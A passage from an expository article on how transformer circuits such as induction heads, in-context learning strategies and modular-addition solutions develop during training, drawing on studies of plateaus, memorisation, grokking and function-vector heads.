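$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}, \qquad q = \frac{e^{\beta p}}{e^{\beta p}+2N-1}.$$

At the start, $p$ is $1/(2N-1)$ and $q$ is $1/(2N)$. While $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small and $N$ is large, the three numbers grow at approximately these rates:

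$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma\,e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

Only $\gamma$ can grow at first, because the rate for $\beta$ contains $\gamma$ and the rate for $\alpha$ contains $\beta$. Neither attention head gets the first useful gradient. It goes to output copying, and learning then works backwards through the circuit:

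1. *Output copying.* The final position holds an average of the whole text, and the correct label makes up $1/(2N)$ of it. Giving this average as the answer is slightly better than giving nothing. The improvement is tiny, since with 16 pairs it lowers the loss from 1 to about 0.97.
2. *Matching.* Now that the network's answer depends on what the final position picks up, attending a little more to the correct label lowers the loss. The matching head can recognise that label because its position contains a trace of the right item. The signal is faint for two reasons: the item is a small part of what the label picked up, and the label is a small part of what the final position picks up. Each of these shares is about $1/(2N)$, so the signal shrinks with $N^2$.
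3. *Previous-token attention.* A stronger trace of the item is useful only to the extent that the matching head responds to it. The gradient for $\alpha$ is therefore zero until $\beta$ has begun to grow, and it increases with $\beta$.

The paper proves that the numbers always reach 1/2 in this order. Output copying takes a time proportional to $N$, and the other two take times proportional to $N^2$. Solving the full equations numerically gives these times, in the same units as for the product model:

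| Ability | Time to reach 1/2 with 16 pairs | Time with 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Output copying | 11 | 22 |
| Matching | 260 | 1,010 |
| Previous-token attention | 450 | 1,775 |

Doubling the number of pairs doubles the first time and roughly quadruples the others.

In a sense, the eye-like explanation is partly right. Nanda and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the previous-token head is useful by itself, but output copying is, and the rest of the circuit develops from it. The plateau at 50% accuracy that Singh and colleagues saw fits this, because a network that could copy labels but not match them would be right half the time.

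### No outside support

The researchers also tested whether anything outside the circuit helped it form. Their simplified network had almost 29,000 weights in one experiment, but they proved that training from zero can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, so 19 numbers are enough to describe them. Only the three numbers that make up an induction circuit ended up large. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero and trained just those three, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

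The circuit therefore needed no scaffold in this setting. The first signals pass through uniform attention, which is the untrained state of the same two heads and disappears as their attention becomes more selective. This temporary role might make uniform attention look like a scaffold, but it isn't a separate structure that training removes.

Each part of this circuit therefore starts in a form too weak to notice, unlike A and B in the original puzzle, which were absent. These weak forms already fit together well enough for gradient descent to improve them.

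### How far the result reaches

The proof relies on several simplifications. All weights start at zero, whereas real networks start with small random weights. The network has one head in each of its two layers, and each layer's output goes into its own space instead of being added to a shared residual stream. The vectors for items, labels and positions are all at right angles to one another, so no item resembles another. Training uses the average gradient over all possible examples, and tokens cannot attend to themselves.

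The proof of the timing also assumes that the question is always about the last pair. Because attention in the first layer is even and the label of pair number $k$ has $2k-1$ tokens before it, an early label contains a much stronger trace of its item than a late one. If questions could be about any pair, the early pairs would probably provide a stronger first signal.

The same researchers also trained a less artificial network, a standard two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks, from random weights on texts with eight pairs. Its trained weights had the same simple structure, with some noise. This result supports the description of the circuit but doesn't test the order in which its parts formed.

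Other work supports the idea that output learning has to come first. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that has to decide whether a particular letter occurs in a word. When they trained the whole network at once, the output weights singled out the right letter before attention did. They then proved that if attention starts out evenly spread and is updated once before the output layer has learned anything about the letter, no amount of later output training can make the network reliable for every possible letter. They also proved that the network does become reliable if the output is updated once, then attention once, and then the output is trained further.

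Bietti and colleagues (2023) showed that training can build an induction head by updating the output matrix first and then two attention matrices. These step-by-step schedules are simplifications, since ordinary training updates all the weights at once. But they are consistent with the calculation above of where a useful signal is available first.

The $N^2$ rule is harder to apply to language models. Under the rule, the wait quadruples when the text doubles in length. This seems to contradict the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, in which doubling the passage length *reduces* the number of updates by about 35%. They explain a similar conflict with an artificial recall task by the fact that longer natural passages contain more repeated word pairs. The same explanation probably applies here, because a text in the task behind the $N^2$ rule contains only one useful match, however long it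 is.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, provide some support for this explanation. They proved that if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among a much larger number of other pairs, the gradient for the induction circuit is about $b$ times as strong. Repetition can therefore offset some of the dilution from a longer text.

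### Random weights and the winning circuit

The calculation shows that an induction circuit can form without a winning ticket in the usual sense, because a network whose weights start at exactly zero contains no useful fragments that arose by chance. When the starting weights are random, chance can still affect which heads form the circuit.

Musat and colleagues examined this in a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. Such a network can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The researchers varied the starting strength of two of the matching connections and recorded which circuit the network formed. In parts of the range, a slight change in the starting weights switched the result from one circuit to another.

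Which circuit won depended only partly on how strong its own parts were at the start. A strong initial matching connection between layers 2 and 3 tended to favour the circuit in those layers. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 seemed to benefit from a strong initial connection between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use.

Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that begin in layer 1 help each other because they share a previous-token head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same layers for different jobs. The starting weights therefore decide the outcome here, but looking at each possible circuit separately isn't enough to predict it.

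The same researchers tested the lottery ticket idea more directly in a two-layer network. After every update, they removed all changes except those along four directions. Three of these directions make up the induction circuit, and the fourth stores memorised associations. The restricted network learned in much the same way as the full one, so these directions behave like a winning ticket that the researchers could specify in advance.

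### Two heads that seem to appear together

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) saw an induction head and its previous-token head appear together. If matching grows before previous-token attention, we might expect the induction head to appear first.

The task replaces words with lists of random numbers. The network reads 8 or 16 such lists and then a final one, which is correlated with one of the earlier lists and independent of the rest. It has to find the matching list and predict a fixed transformation of the list that came after it. The lists are new and random each time, so there are no associations to memorise. The network can identify the matching list only by comparing it with the final one.

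Gonon and colleagues trained small versions of the standard Llama 3 and GPT-2 language model designs, usually with two layers of nine heads each. They scored every head on its average attention to the previous position and on its attention from the final position to the position after the match, then tracked the highest score of each kind. Both stayed low during the plateau and rose to nearly 1 as the loss dropped. In one run, no head stood out at step 120, but by step 200 the first layer contained previous-token heads and the second contained induction heads.

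On harder versions of the task, the change came later and more gradually, but the scores and the loss still changed together. The same pattern appeared in networks with up to 32 layers. One-layer networks never solved the task, even though their scores rose somewhat.

These results look like a conflict with the earlier calculation, but the two studies measured different things. Gonon and colleagues measured shares of attention, whereas $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the scores that the softmax turns into shares. Since the softmax uses exponentials, a score can grow for a long time before the share changes noticeably. The equations for 16 pairs show how large the difference is:

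| Time | Share of attention from the last label to its item | Share from the final position to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 1.00 |
| 450, when $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 | 5% | 3% | 0.97 |
| 600 | 17% | 4% | 0.94 |
| About 625 | About 60% | About 20% | 0.50 |

The induction head has emerged at time 450 by the paper's definition, but attention is still almost even and the loss has hardly changed. Both heads then become selective within a short period around the drop in loss. If Gonon and colleagues had measured attention in this simplified network, they would have seen the two heads appear almost together here too. They might have seen the previous-token head appear slightly earlier, because its share passes 50% first.

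The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. In the experiments that checked the calculation's predicted times, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ counted as having emerged at 0.1 instead of 0.5, to make the gap between them easier to see.

The two sets of results are compatible, but the Gaussian experiments don't confirm the predicted order because they didn't measure output copying, which should come first. They also used Adam, random starting weights and many heads, any of which could change the order. A better test would record the attention scores before the softmax throughout the plateau.

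The Gaussian networks do match the calculation at the starting point. With eight lists, a head that attends almost evenly already has a previous-token score of about 0.34, because positions near the beginning have few others to attend to. The induction head starts with a score of about 0.13.

### What networks do during a plateau

A network on a plateau should already be doing something useful, even if it is only the equivalent of copying an average of the text. Gopalani and Hu found such *partial solutions* in several small transformers. A network trained to add neighbouring numbers soon got the first answer right, which only required copying the first number, but failed on the others. When the task was to add numbers of several digits, the network first learned the final carry. A network that had to rearrange a list in a given order went through a stage of copying the right numbers into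 the wrong positions.

The networks also began to repeat answers in the task with neighbouring numbers, where the share of answers identical to the next one rose to about 80% within roughly 50 training steps. The hidden states behind these answers became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Neither pattern was present before training.

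The network used only a few different tokens over and over even in a task where neighbouring answers were never equal, so repetition in the training data was not the cause. Repetition seems to be easy for a transformer to learn. When the correct answer was one token repeated, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

Gopalani and Hu traced the similarity to the attention layer, because the hidden states became nearly parallel only after it. The tenfold boost to attention on the right positions, which sped up learning, also reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6. They do not explain why training produces this state. Broad attention is one plausible reason, because neighbouring positions would then receive almost the same mixture of tokens and produce almost the same output.

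Language models also go through an early stage in which they produce nearly identical hidden states. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. These measurements don't connect the end of that stage to any particular circuit.

The slow part in these tasks was learning where to attend. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same bottleneck in a task where each answer depends on a few positions in a list of binary digits. Longer lists produced longer plateaus, except when the researchers intervened to help the network with its attention. Networks with different starting weights learned different parts of the task first, and at different times.

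Gopalani and Hu consider it an open question why attention learns slowly. For the induction task, the calculation explains at least part of this. Output copying gets its signal directly from the error, but the signals for attention also depend on how well other parts of the circuit work, and those parts are weak at first.

If the parts grow throughout the plateau, useful training examples should matter throughout it as well. Chen and colleagues found this in Pythia models and describe it as steady accumulation. The samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly across the training they studied, even though the induction score jumped. The potentiating mutations in the citrate-eating bacteria had to spread by chance or because of some other benefit, whereas gradients from the loss that an induction circuit eventually lowers can strengthen its parts from the start.

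## Simpler solutions that come first, and whether they help

A network on a plateau has often already learned a simpler solution. That solution could be a scaffold, which a later circuit needs only while it forms, or a stepping stone, which makes the circuit easier to reach. It could also compete with the circuit and delay it, or just be quicker to learn and have no effect on what the network learns later.

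Loss curves can look similar in all of these cases. A better test is to make the simpler solution useless or unavailable and see whether the circuit appears later, which means the simpler solution was helping, or sooner, which means it was delaying the circuit. In Avida, EQU never evolved when the simpler operations earned no reward, so those operations were stepping stones. The results for neural networks are more mixed.

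### Counting single tokens before pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on texts generated by Markov chains, which pick each token at random with probabilities that depend only on the previous token. Every training text came from a new chain with its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the text itself. Most chains used only two or three different tokens.

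Suppose the text so far is A A A B B B B B B A. There are three obvious ways to predict the next token:

| Strategy | What it uses | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly | Nothing | 50% |
| Count single tokens | 4 of the 10 tokens are A | 40% |
| Count pairs | 2 of the 3 earlier A's had another A after them | 60% |

Pair counting is the right strategy for a Markov chain. If the current token has occurred $N$ times before and token $j$ came next $c_j$ times, the best estimate for token $j$ is

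$$\frac{c_j+1}{N+k},$$

where $k$ is the number of different tokens. In the example, this is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%.

The networks learned to count pairs with an induction circuit. Its later head attends to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current token and averages the information from those positions. Edelman and colleagues call this a *statistical induction head* because it produces a set of probabilities instead of copying one token.

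The networks used all three strategies in turn. Their loss fell quickly to the level of single-token counting, stayed close to it for a long time, and then dropped almost to the best possible level. Their predictions followed the same sequence. They were closest to those of single-token counting during the plateau and shifted towards those of pair counting at the second drop. The loss of a one-layer transformer never dropped a second time.

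To find out whether the middle stage helped, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on other mixtures of chains that varied in how informative single-token counts were, then tested every network on the original mixture. When single-token counts were no better than guessing, the networks learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, which is the opposite of what happened in Avida.

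One likely reason is that single-token counting leaves less to gain from pair counting. With two possible tokens, long texts and the original mixture of chains, guessing evenly gives an average loss of 0.69. Single-token counts lower it to about 0.56, and pair counts to about 0.48. Single-token counting therefore achieves about 60% of the possible improvement, and pair counting adds only the other 40%.

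Single-token counting may also push the first layer in the wrong direction. Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the first layer sets how far back the network attends and the second layer matches tokens. The first training step begins to improve the matching, but it moves the first layer mainly towards attending to the current token instead of the previous one. When the first layer attends to the current token and the second layer hardly matches anything, the network is a single-token counter. The first layer begins to shift towards the previous token only at the second step, once matching has improved. When single-token counts are uninformative, the strong pull towards the current token disappears.

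The simplified network spends little or no time counting single tokens, so it can't fully explain the long plateau in the transformers. But it did predict that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would also develop a tendency to look back three or five tokens, which is useless for this task. The researchers found the same pattern in real transformers.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a more general reason for such plateaus. It proves that if a task requires counting runs of tokens of a certain length, weights that count shorter runs are *near-stationary points*, where the gradient is close to zero if the text is long and the weights are large. A network that gets near such a point leaves it slowly. This fits another experiment by Edelman and colleagues, in which each token depended on the previous two. The network first guessed evenly, then counted single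 tokens, then pairs, and finally triples.

A slow stage on one route doesn't prove that a faster route exists, so the evidence that single-token counting is a rival to the final solution comes mainly from the experiment with altered chains. That experiment changed the data as well as how useful the simpler solution was, and Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the final one. Counting single tokens might also help, because the network has to learn to copy what it attends to into its answer, and the induction circuit needs the same ability. If so, counting still delayed the circuit more than it helped.

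### Memorised associations and a weaker gradient

A simpler solution can slow a circuit's development even if the two share no parts. Musat and colleagues studied this with a task that a network can partly solve from memory. In their example, the name "Alan" usually comes before "Turing" in computer science books but sometimes before another surname, such as "Baker". A network can learn the usual surname during training (in-weights learning) or look for the surname that followed "Alan" earlier in the same text (in-context learning).

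Their network learned the usual associations first. Storing them took one adjustable quantity, whereas the induction circuit needed three. Once the network had learned the associations, it made almost no error on ordinary cases such as "Alan Turing", and examples without error produce no gradient for any circuit. The induction circuit could then learn only from the remaining examples.

Let $f_r$ be the share of questions about rare tokens, which have no usual partner to memorise. Let $f_v$ be the share of questions about common tokens in which the right answer differs from the usual partner. Musat and colleagues proved that memorisation reduces the induction circuit's gradient to approximately the fraction

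$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If both shares are 0.1, rare tokens contribute 10% and common tokens with an unusual partner contribute 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The gradient is then 19% as strong as it would be without memorisation.

| Rare tokens ($f_r$) | Unusual partners ($f_v$) | Gradient that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 55% |
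| 1 | Not applicable | 100% |

With ordinary gradient descent, the circuit would take about five times as long to form if its gradient were 19% as strong throughout. The delay could be shorter with Adam, which takes larger steps relative to the gradient for weights whose gradients are small.

The formula assumes that memorisation is complete, the vocabulary is large and the usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the text. The last assumption sometimes fails in the researchers' experiments, which had only 16 common tokens. In the training run they describe most fully, 90% of tokens were rare and no partners were unusual. The formula predicts only a 10% reduction there, so that run is a weak test of it.

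Musat and colleagues also removed parts of the trained network to find out what each one did:

| Parts they kept | Accuracy when only the text helps | Accuracy when only memory helps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77% | 22% |
| The three parts of the induction circuit | 75% | 10% |
| The memorised associations | 1% | 99% |

The induction circuit works almost as well without the memorised associations, but its accuracy falls to 5% or less when any one of its own three parts is missing. The associations are still in the network and are 99% accurate when tested alone, but the full network seldom gives the memorised answer on the same test, probably because the induction circuit's output outweighs it.

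The memorised associations compete with the induction circuit by removing the error from which it would have learned. They aren't a scaffold for it, because induction circuits also formed when every token was rare and there was nothing to memorise.

Those experiments with only rare tokens used the three-layer network in which three different induction circuits can form. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong initial matching connection between layers 2 and 3, even though it doesn't use that connection. Musat and colleagues suggest that the connection strengthens a rival circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the third circuit, in layers 1 and 3, and so allows the circuit in layers 1 and 2 to win. Their evidence is which circuit won from each of several thousand starting points, along with the training curves from 12 of them. An experiment that blocked the suppression would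 be a stronger test.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Memorisation came first in that task, but it can also come later. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a network that first learned to use the text and later came to rely on memory.

The task was like the one in their 2024 clamping experiments, where the network labelled a third image of a handwritten character by matching it to one of the first two. This time the matching images were usually in different people's handwriting, and every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels. They used 12,800 characters, with 20 images of each.

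The researchers used four tests to find out which strategy the network was using:

| What the text contains | Result if the network relies on the text | Result if it relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| The matching character, with a label the network has not learned for it | Right | A guess |
| Neither the matching character nor its label | A guess | Right |
| The correct label, attached to a different character | A guess | Right |
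| Both characters, with their labels swapped | The label in the text | The label from training |

In-context learning appeared first and dominated. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, the network could use both in-context learning and memory, and it gradually shifted towards memory. Eventually in-context learning disappeared.

In the strategy that replaced it, the network used memory to decide which of the two labels in the text belonged to the third image. The network barely beat guessing when the correct label was missing from the text, so it was not relying on memory alone. Singh and colleagues call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*, and a shorter name is "hybrid strategy."

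The two strategies shared most of the second layer, where heads attended to one of the labels and copied it to the output. They differed in the first layer. Its heads at first attended to the previous token, which connects each label to the image before it, but later attended to their own position instead. The researchers think these heads were then turning each label into a typical image of its character, which the second layer could compare with the third image, but they couldn't confirm this directly.

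To find where the change happened, they combined weights from different points in the same training run. When they gave earlier versions of the network the final second layer, all the versions from after the initial plateau behaved almost as before. When they instead kept the first layer from one point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on. The switch between strategies therefore took place in the first layer, and the second layer's induction heads took on a role in the new strategy with little change, which in evolutionary terms is co-option.

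The hybrid strategy also came to depend on more parts than it needs. A one-layer network can learn it, but the two-layer network relied heavily on its first layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowered accuracy on the test with a misplaced label from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The task doesn't require this dependence, which results from how training built the strategy in this network.

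### Help from a strategy that wins later

It seems strange that in-context learning appeared if the network would end up with something else. Singh and colleagues tested whether the hybrid strategy had helped in-context learning form. They trained a new network on examples with randomly assigned labels, so that only in-context learning could work. This network went a long time without improving, whereas in-context learning had formed much sooner when memory was also useful.

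They then copied the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run into a new network and kept them fixed. This network learned quickly when trained on the random labels. But the original run had gone through a period of in-context learning, which might have left something useful in those weights, so they repeated the experiment with weights from a network trained only on examples where the hybrid strategy works and in-context learning doesn't.

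In-context learning formed with weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into training, but not with earlier or later ones. The second layer was probably too undeveloped to help before then and too specialised afterwards. A partly formed hybrid strategy can therefore supply parts that in-context learning needs.

A fully learned hybrid strategy prevents in-context learning. When the researchers switched the network trained only on the hybrid strategy to the original examples, in-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*.

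The hybrid strategy can form without in-context learning, both in one-layer networks and on data where in-context learning is useless. It therefore doesn't need in-context learning as a scaffold, even though in-context learning comes first and then disappears, as a scaffold would. In the experiments, the hybrid strategy instead helped in-context learning, which it eventually replaced. This was possible because gradient descent was building both at once, and a strategy can contribute parts long before it determines the network's answers.

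Singh and colleagues captured these effects by extending the product model from their earlier work. The in-context strategy needs three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hybrid strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so the two share $b$ and $c$. With stars for the finished lists, the loss is

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \kappa\lVert ad\rVert^2.$$

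The two errors multiply each other, so improving either strategy lowers the loss. Because of the constant $\mu$, even a perfect in-context strategy leaves some loss, which favours the hybrid strategy in the long run. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ together, because the first layer can't fully support both strategies. In the simulation, $d$ contained 160 numbers and $a$ only 20, so $d$ took longer to learn. The in-context strategy formed first, and then $a$ shrank back to zero as $d$ grew.

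The simulation also showed the hybrid strategy briefly getting slightly worse when the in-context strategy was nearly complete. The researchers then went back to the transformer's loss curves and found a similar dip.

According to the model, in-context learning should also persist if $\mu$ is zero, because the strategy that forms faster then has no long-term disadvantage. In-context learning had the harder task because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy matched a drawing to a fixed label. The researchers removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the text identical to the third image, and in-context learning then persisted. It also persisted with this change in a 12-layer transformer with longer texts, although in-context learning fades much more slowly in that network and had only partly faded by the end of training even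 without the change.

### Memorisation before modular addition

Networks that train repeatedly on a small dataset can also memorise the answers before they learn a general rule. Nanda and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100% at around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

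The finished network places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It then scores each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ with terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

This equals 1 when $c$ is right. With $k=1$, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so one circle separates some answers poorly. The network used five values of $k$, called frequencies. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the five scores separates the right answer more clearly from the rest.

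Once they understood this circuit, Nanda and colleagues could follow its growth in two ways. The *restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output, and it measures how well the circuit would do by itself. The *excluded loss* removes those frequencies and measures how well the rest of the network does on the training pairs, mostly through memorisation. The two measures divide training into three phases:

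| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary losses hardly change while the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the general rule. Test loss drops suddenly only after the circuit has formed, as the network loses the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit on new pairs. Nobody could have calculated these measures without first analysing the finished network to find its five frequencies.

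Many possible circuits compete to become the final one. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circles for all possible frequencies in a similar task and found that only three to five usually survived. A frequency that was stronger in the random starting weights was more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85, and artificially strengthening one could make its survival almost certain. But the task required several circles together. Networks reduced to one circle could not do it, two still gave a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. In equations fitted to the circles' growth, some pairs appeared to help each other and others to compete.

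### Whether memorisation is a scaffold

Memorisation in this task comes before the circuit and disappears once the circuit is complete, as a scaffold would. If it were a scaffold, preventing it should make the circuit harder to form. But when Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, training and test loss fell together, and the networks still learned to add with circles without a separate memorisation phase. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise reports that the delay before generalisation depends on a small training set, and used 20% of the pairs to produce it.

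A large training set makes memorisation less likely because every new example adds something to memorise, while the general rule stays the same. With 401 in place of 113, 30% of the pairs is about 48,000 examples instead of 3,800, and the networks generalised immediately.

Memorisation is not what makes learning sudden either. Nanda and colleagues also trained transformers on three tasks with new random examples at every step, which left almost nothing to memorise:

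- *Adding five-digit numbers.* The network learned the six digits of the answer in separate drops. One of these, around step 270, is invisible in the average loss because it overlaps with another.
- *Continuing a repeated stretch of random tokens.* This is their induction task from before, with its sharp drop in the loss.
- *Finding the one token of a special kind in a list.* The loss dropped sharply here too.

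Training and test loss stayed together in all three tasks. When the researchers instead reused a fixed set of 700 examples for addition, or 512 for the other tasks, the networks memorised them first and test loss dropped later. Limited data added the memorisation phase and the delay, but the networks learned suddenly even without it. Nanda and colleagues attribute this sudden learning to parts that make each other more useful as they improve, as in the product model.

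In the modular addition task, memorisation is better described as a rival to the circuit. Once a network has memorised its training pairs, little error remains to move it towards the general rule, much as in Musat and colleagues' task. In these experiments, it was mainly *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, that moved the network towards the circuit. Weight decay favours the circuit because it can reach the same training loss as memorisation with smaller weights. Without weight decay or another method that discourages memorisation, the networks never formed the circuit. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes the stage after memorisation as a search for the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly.

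The delay therefore requires a memorised solution with larger weights than the general one. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this on other tasks. All 20 networks showed grokking on modular multiplication, where memorisation needed large weights. None did on *sparse parity*, where the task is to tell whether an odd number of a few particular digits are 1. Memorisation needed smaller weights than the final solution on this task, and the networks directly learned which digits mattered.

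More data doesn't always bring the general rule sooner, though. In the algorithmic task studied in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), networks generalised after the fewest updates with a training set of intermediate size, and larger sets slowed them down. Near the smallest size at which networks generalised, adding examples also made them fit the whole training set faster. A likely explanation is that a partly learned rule already gave the right answer to some examples, so the network had less to memorise.

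Memorised facts can also be part of a general solution. In an experiment from *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), networks had to add up the values of three images. Ten of the images, each worth a number from 0 to 9, appeared only once in the training set. The tests combined two of these rare images in ways that had never occurred in training. Several kinds of network that had memorised the rare images did reasonably well, and better than networks that strong weight decay had kept from memorising them. The networks still needed the memorised values to work out each new sum, so memorisation neither competed with the general solution nor became unnecessary once the networks had learned it.

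## Reuse of attention heads in language models

In the handwritten-character task, a strategy based on memory came to use second-layer heads that had earlier been used for in-context learning. Singh and colleagues could show this because their network was small and the task allowed only a few strategies. A language model learns thousands of things at once, which makes it harder to find out whether a head that has one function now had a different one earlier in training.

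### Explaining a structure by its history

Most research on circuits examines networks only after training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticises this in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She argues that unless we know how a structure developed, it is hard to tell a useful explanation of it from a pleasing story. The structure could be essential, or it could be a side effect of training or a leftover from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone.

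Saphra's best example of a leftover comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she explains that networks perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from developing, although it's natural to assume that a network needs them to recognise those classes. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, cite later work that identified the neurons as remnants of early training.

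In a 2026 position paper, the same group calls for a science of training. Researchers usually ask why a model gave a particular answer, and the group wants them to ask why the model developed the behaviour at all. A good theory should eventually let them predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and design training to produce the properties they want. Some critics think networks are too complicated, and training too random, for such a theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes. This is a fair answer, but their main example of successful prediction is the loss that a model of a given size will reach, which researchers can predict without knowing anything about circuits.

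Saphra's argument is strongest for claims about why a structure exists. She accepts that studying a finished network is enough to establish simpler facts, such as which neurons respond to a certain property of the text. She also warns that establishing causes requires interventions, not just watching a network train.

To show co-option in a network, researchers would therefore have to follow one component through training, identify its old and new functions, and test whether the old function helped the new one develop. The test is necessary because a head is only a position in the network, and gradient descent can change all of its weights, so a head could take on a new function without keeping anything from the old one.

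### Function-vector heads that began like induction heads

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo". The model can't copy this answer, because "Cairo" doesn't occur in the prompt, so it has to work out from the examples that the task is to name capitals. Some attention heads output a *function vector*, which encodes the task. Adding this vector to the model's computation can make the model name capitals even when the prompt has no useful examples.

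Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these *function-vector heads* with induction heads in 12 models, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored each head in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in those prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate it.
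3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If the probability rose from 5% to 12%, for example, the head would score 0.07 on that prompt.

Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, so removing many induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads of each kind but kept any that were in the top 2% on the other score.

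In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect. Olsson and colleagues' broader measure is how much the loss falls later in a text. On that measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in most of the larger models.

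Yin and Steinhardt then examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had earlier scored as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

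This looks like co-option, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider another explanation, that these heads do both jobs and score lower on induction as their attention becomes more varied. Neither explanation fits all the evidence, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and removing function-vector heads that score low on induction still does a lot of damage. The study doesn't show that the first role is needed for the second, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing by removing induction heads during training.

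The one-way pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems, because induction heads formed about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads. A head that switched roles would almost have to switch from induction to function-vector, whether or not the first role helped.

The induction score is also limited because it measures where a head attends, not what the head contributes. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) followed a set of heads with a different attention pattern through 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. The pattern grew more distinct, but the heads didn't become more important for the tasks tested. The new role may also be two separate roles, since *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divided function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers".

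### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, nearly ran the missing test. They first tried resetting the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3, but training then produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they penalised the attention pattern instead, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position.

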